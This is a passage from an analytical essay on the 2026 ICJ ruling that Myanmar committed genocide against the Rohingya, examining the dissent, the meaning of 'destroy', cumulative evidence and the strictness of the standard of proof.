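No single rival explanation accounts well for every row, which is roughly what the Court concluded. But each row has at least one rival explanation that partly accounts for it.

### Aims that coexist

The Court also held that an intent to destroy a group can exist alongside other aims. According to Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026), identifying a military objective does not by itself rule out genocidal intent.

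Because a state can have several aims at once, Myanmar could not win merely by proving that it was fighting insurgents. The accuser has to exclude every explanation that leaves out the intent to destroy. This means ruling out that Myanmar was fighting insurgents without trying to destroy anyone, but not that it was fighting insurgents and also trying to destroy the Rohingya.

The same is true of our landlord. Of the 66 landlords who chose January and refused the heaters, 48 were trying to get their tenants out, and half of those were also trying to avoid a breakdown. So the neighbour needs to show that our landlord was trying to get his tenants out, but not that he had no worries about his boiler. The 18 landlords who weren't trying to get anybody out make up 27% of the 66, so the neighbour would lose under the Court's standard.

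But if aims can coexist, so can the rival aims. An army might want both to punish the Rohingya and to expel them. Punishment would explain the attacks on people who were fleeing, and expulsion would explain the new settlements. Judges who reject each aim because it leaves one of these facts unexplained have not yet given a reason to reject the two together.

The best evidence against that combination is probably the Court's finding about births. According to Davar's Hebrew news report *בית הדין הבינלאומי לצדק בהאג*, the judges found that soldiers used sexual violence to damage the Rohingya's will and ability to have children. Iwasawa also said that the killing of infants supported an inference that the army meant to prevent births. An army that wants people to live somewhere else has no need to stop them having children there. But nobody observed this purpose directly either, so the judges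 had to infer it from the violence, and someone who thinks the soldiers wanted to terrorise or punish will explain the same violence differently.

### What the six dissenting judges thought

Vice-President Sebutinde and Judges Tomka, Abraham, Xue, Nolte and Kress wrote a joint dissent. A side with no judge of its own nationality on the Court may choose one to sit in the case. Myanmar chose Kress, and The Gambia chose Navi Pillay, who voted with the majority. Without Kress and Pillay, the vote was eight to five.

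The six dissenters had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but they thought that forced displacement and collective punishment could each reasonably explain the evidence. In *Gambia v. Myanmar* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Milanovic attributes this conclusion to their view that the majority had read the word "destroy" more flexibly than before and, more importantly, had taken a much more flexible approach to evidence.

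#### The meaning of "destroy"

Aceris Law reports that the majority thought a group could be destroyed without killing or physically injuring its members. It pointed out that the Convention's list includes serious mental harm and the forcible transfer of children, either of which can end a group's existence. It added that destroying a group's cultural heritage is not genocide by itself.

The majority's reading of the list is reasonable, but it affects the whole process of elimination. If "destroy" means "kill", an army that lets most of a people escape seems to have wanted something else. If it also includes breaking a people up so badly that it can't survive as a group, a sufficiently violent expulsion may be a way of destroying it. Expulsion, the rival aim, then overlaps with the aim the judges are testing for, and evidence for one becomes evidence for the other.

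Cohen and Shany (2026) similarly argue in *Gambia v. Myanmar* that the Court's approach makes it hard to distinguish genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that this won't necessarily make the Convention more protective.

#### Adding up the evidence

The dissenters also objected that the majority had weakened the standard of proof by accumulating contextual evidence. Akin counts nine factors in the majority's reasoning, including discrimination and the scale of the violence.

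An invented calculation shows why they might worry. Suppose we start with odds of 1 to 9 that the army wanted to destroy the Rohingya and not merely expel them. Suppose too that each of the nine factors is twice as likely if it wanted to destroy them. If the factors are independent, we multiply by two nine times:

1/9 × 2⁹ = 512/9

This is a probability of about 98%. But hate speech, discrimination and the targeting of Rohingya villages may all result from the same hostility, and an army that wanted only to expel the Rohingya would also have been hostile to them. If the nine factors provide only as much evidence as three independent ones, the odds fall to 8 to 9, a probability of about 47%.

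The majority was nevertheless right to consider the factors together. No single factor could have met the standard, so judges who took them one at a time would have rejected the claim however many there were. The strength of the combined evidence depends on how much each factor adds once we know the others, and a list of factors doesn't show that.

#### What the split vote shows

The day after the judgment, a spokeswoman for Myanmar's president called it unfair because the judges had not been unanimous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Myanmar dismisses the U.N. court’s ruling on its responsibility for Rohingya genocide* (2026). But courts regularly decide hard cases by majority, and requiring unanimity would give every judge a veto.

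But her complaint has more force here than usual, because the majority had to find that no other explanation was reasonable, and six judges who had studied the same evidence thought two others were. Those judges may have been wrong, and part of their disagreement was about the meaning of a word rather than what the army wanted. Even so, the vote gives outsiders reason to be less certain than the majority, which described itself as "fully convinced".

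### Why the incitement claim failed

The Gambia also claimed that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited private individuals to commit genocide. The Court rejected this claim by 14 votes to one, although it found that the army had organised a network of Facebook accounts that portrayed the Rohingya as a threat.

According to Davar, the Court thought that some of the posts were attempts to encourage violence against the Rohingya as a group. But it did not find that their writers had the specific intent to destroy the group, or that readers understood the posts that way.

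So at least eight of the nine judges who found this intent behind the operations thought it unproven behind the posts. The two findings are compatible, because an army that is trying to destroy a people in its villages might post hostile messages about them merely to win public support. In assessing the operations, the judges could also combine the posts with the killings, the rapes and the other evidence, so less depended on the posts. The incitement claim depended on the purpose of the posts themselves.

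### Whether the standard is too strict

A few months before the judgment, Opinio Juris argued that the Court's rules of evidence were designed to make findings of genocide rare. There is a good case for making them rare. As we have seen, people who suffer a harm tend to assume that someone wanted it, and outcomes seem more predictable in hindsight. Genocide is about the gravest accusation one state can make against another, and a court that found it too readily would sometimes blame a government for an aim it never had.

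The case against the standard is that those who commit genocide rarely admit it. Genocide also usually happens during a war or while people are being driven from their homes, so a state can nearly always offer a military or territorial aim as another explanation. The Convention lets the Court rule only on genocide, so a state that persuades the judges it was merely expelling people may avoid any judgment on the expulsion. And if a state could benefit from gaps in the evidence, it would have a reason to create them.

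The 2026 judgment deals with some of this. A military aim is no longer a defence by itself, and a state that keeps investigators out can't expect the judges to resolve every gap in the evidence in its favour. The finding against Myanmar shows that an accuser can meet the standard, at least as the majority applied it. But the majority rejected a claim that Myanmar had imposed living conditions meant to destroy the Rohingya, because the evidence did not show that the restrictions on food, movement and medical care could have killed a substantial part of the group over time.

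It is less clear how strict the standard is. Milanovic sees no practical difference between "fully conclusive" evidence and proof beyond reasonable doubt, and Myanmar's side made the same argument in a speech that moigovnews (2026) published. But "the only reasonable inference" could be a different standard, because the result could depend on how finely the judges divide the alternative explanations. Suppose they call an explanation reasonable if it is at least 5% likely. One alternative at 6% would then defeat a case that was 94% certain. If there were instead five alternatives at 4% each, the judges would reject them all, and the accuser would win despite a 20% chance that there was no intent to destroy.

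Judges can avoid this by also asking, after they have rejected the rival explanations one by one, how likely it is that at least one explanation without the intent to destroy is true. This would also cover combinations such as punishment and expulsion. With this step, requiring a single reasonable inference seems a sensible protection against false findings, mainly because judges must write down the alternatives and say what is wrong with each. The requirement can't resolve a disagreement about what counts as destruction, which judges have to settle first.

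Commentators disagree about whether the Court has become less strict. The criminologist Mark Kersten says the standard did not change. Milanovic agrees that the wording is the same, but thinks the Court was more flexible about facts than it had been in the Yugoslav cases. It relied mainly on UN investigators in the Myanmar case, whereas it could rely on a criminal tribunal's judgments in the earlier ones. He considers it an open question whether Bosnia and Croatia would have won under the newer approach.

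The next big test may be South Africa's case against Israel over the war in Gaza. Israel denies committing genocide, and the Court has not yet ruled. Written arguments are due to continue until May 2029. Milanovic points out that most of the deaths in Gaza happened during the fighting, while most of the Rohingya victims were already under the army's control. The judges will therefore have to consider much more seriously whether the deaths were a side effect of attacks on fighters.
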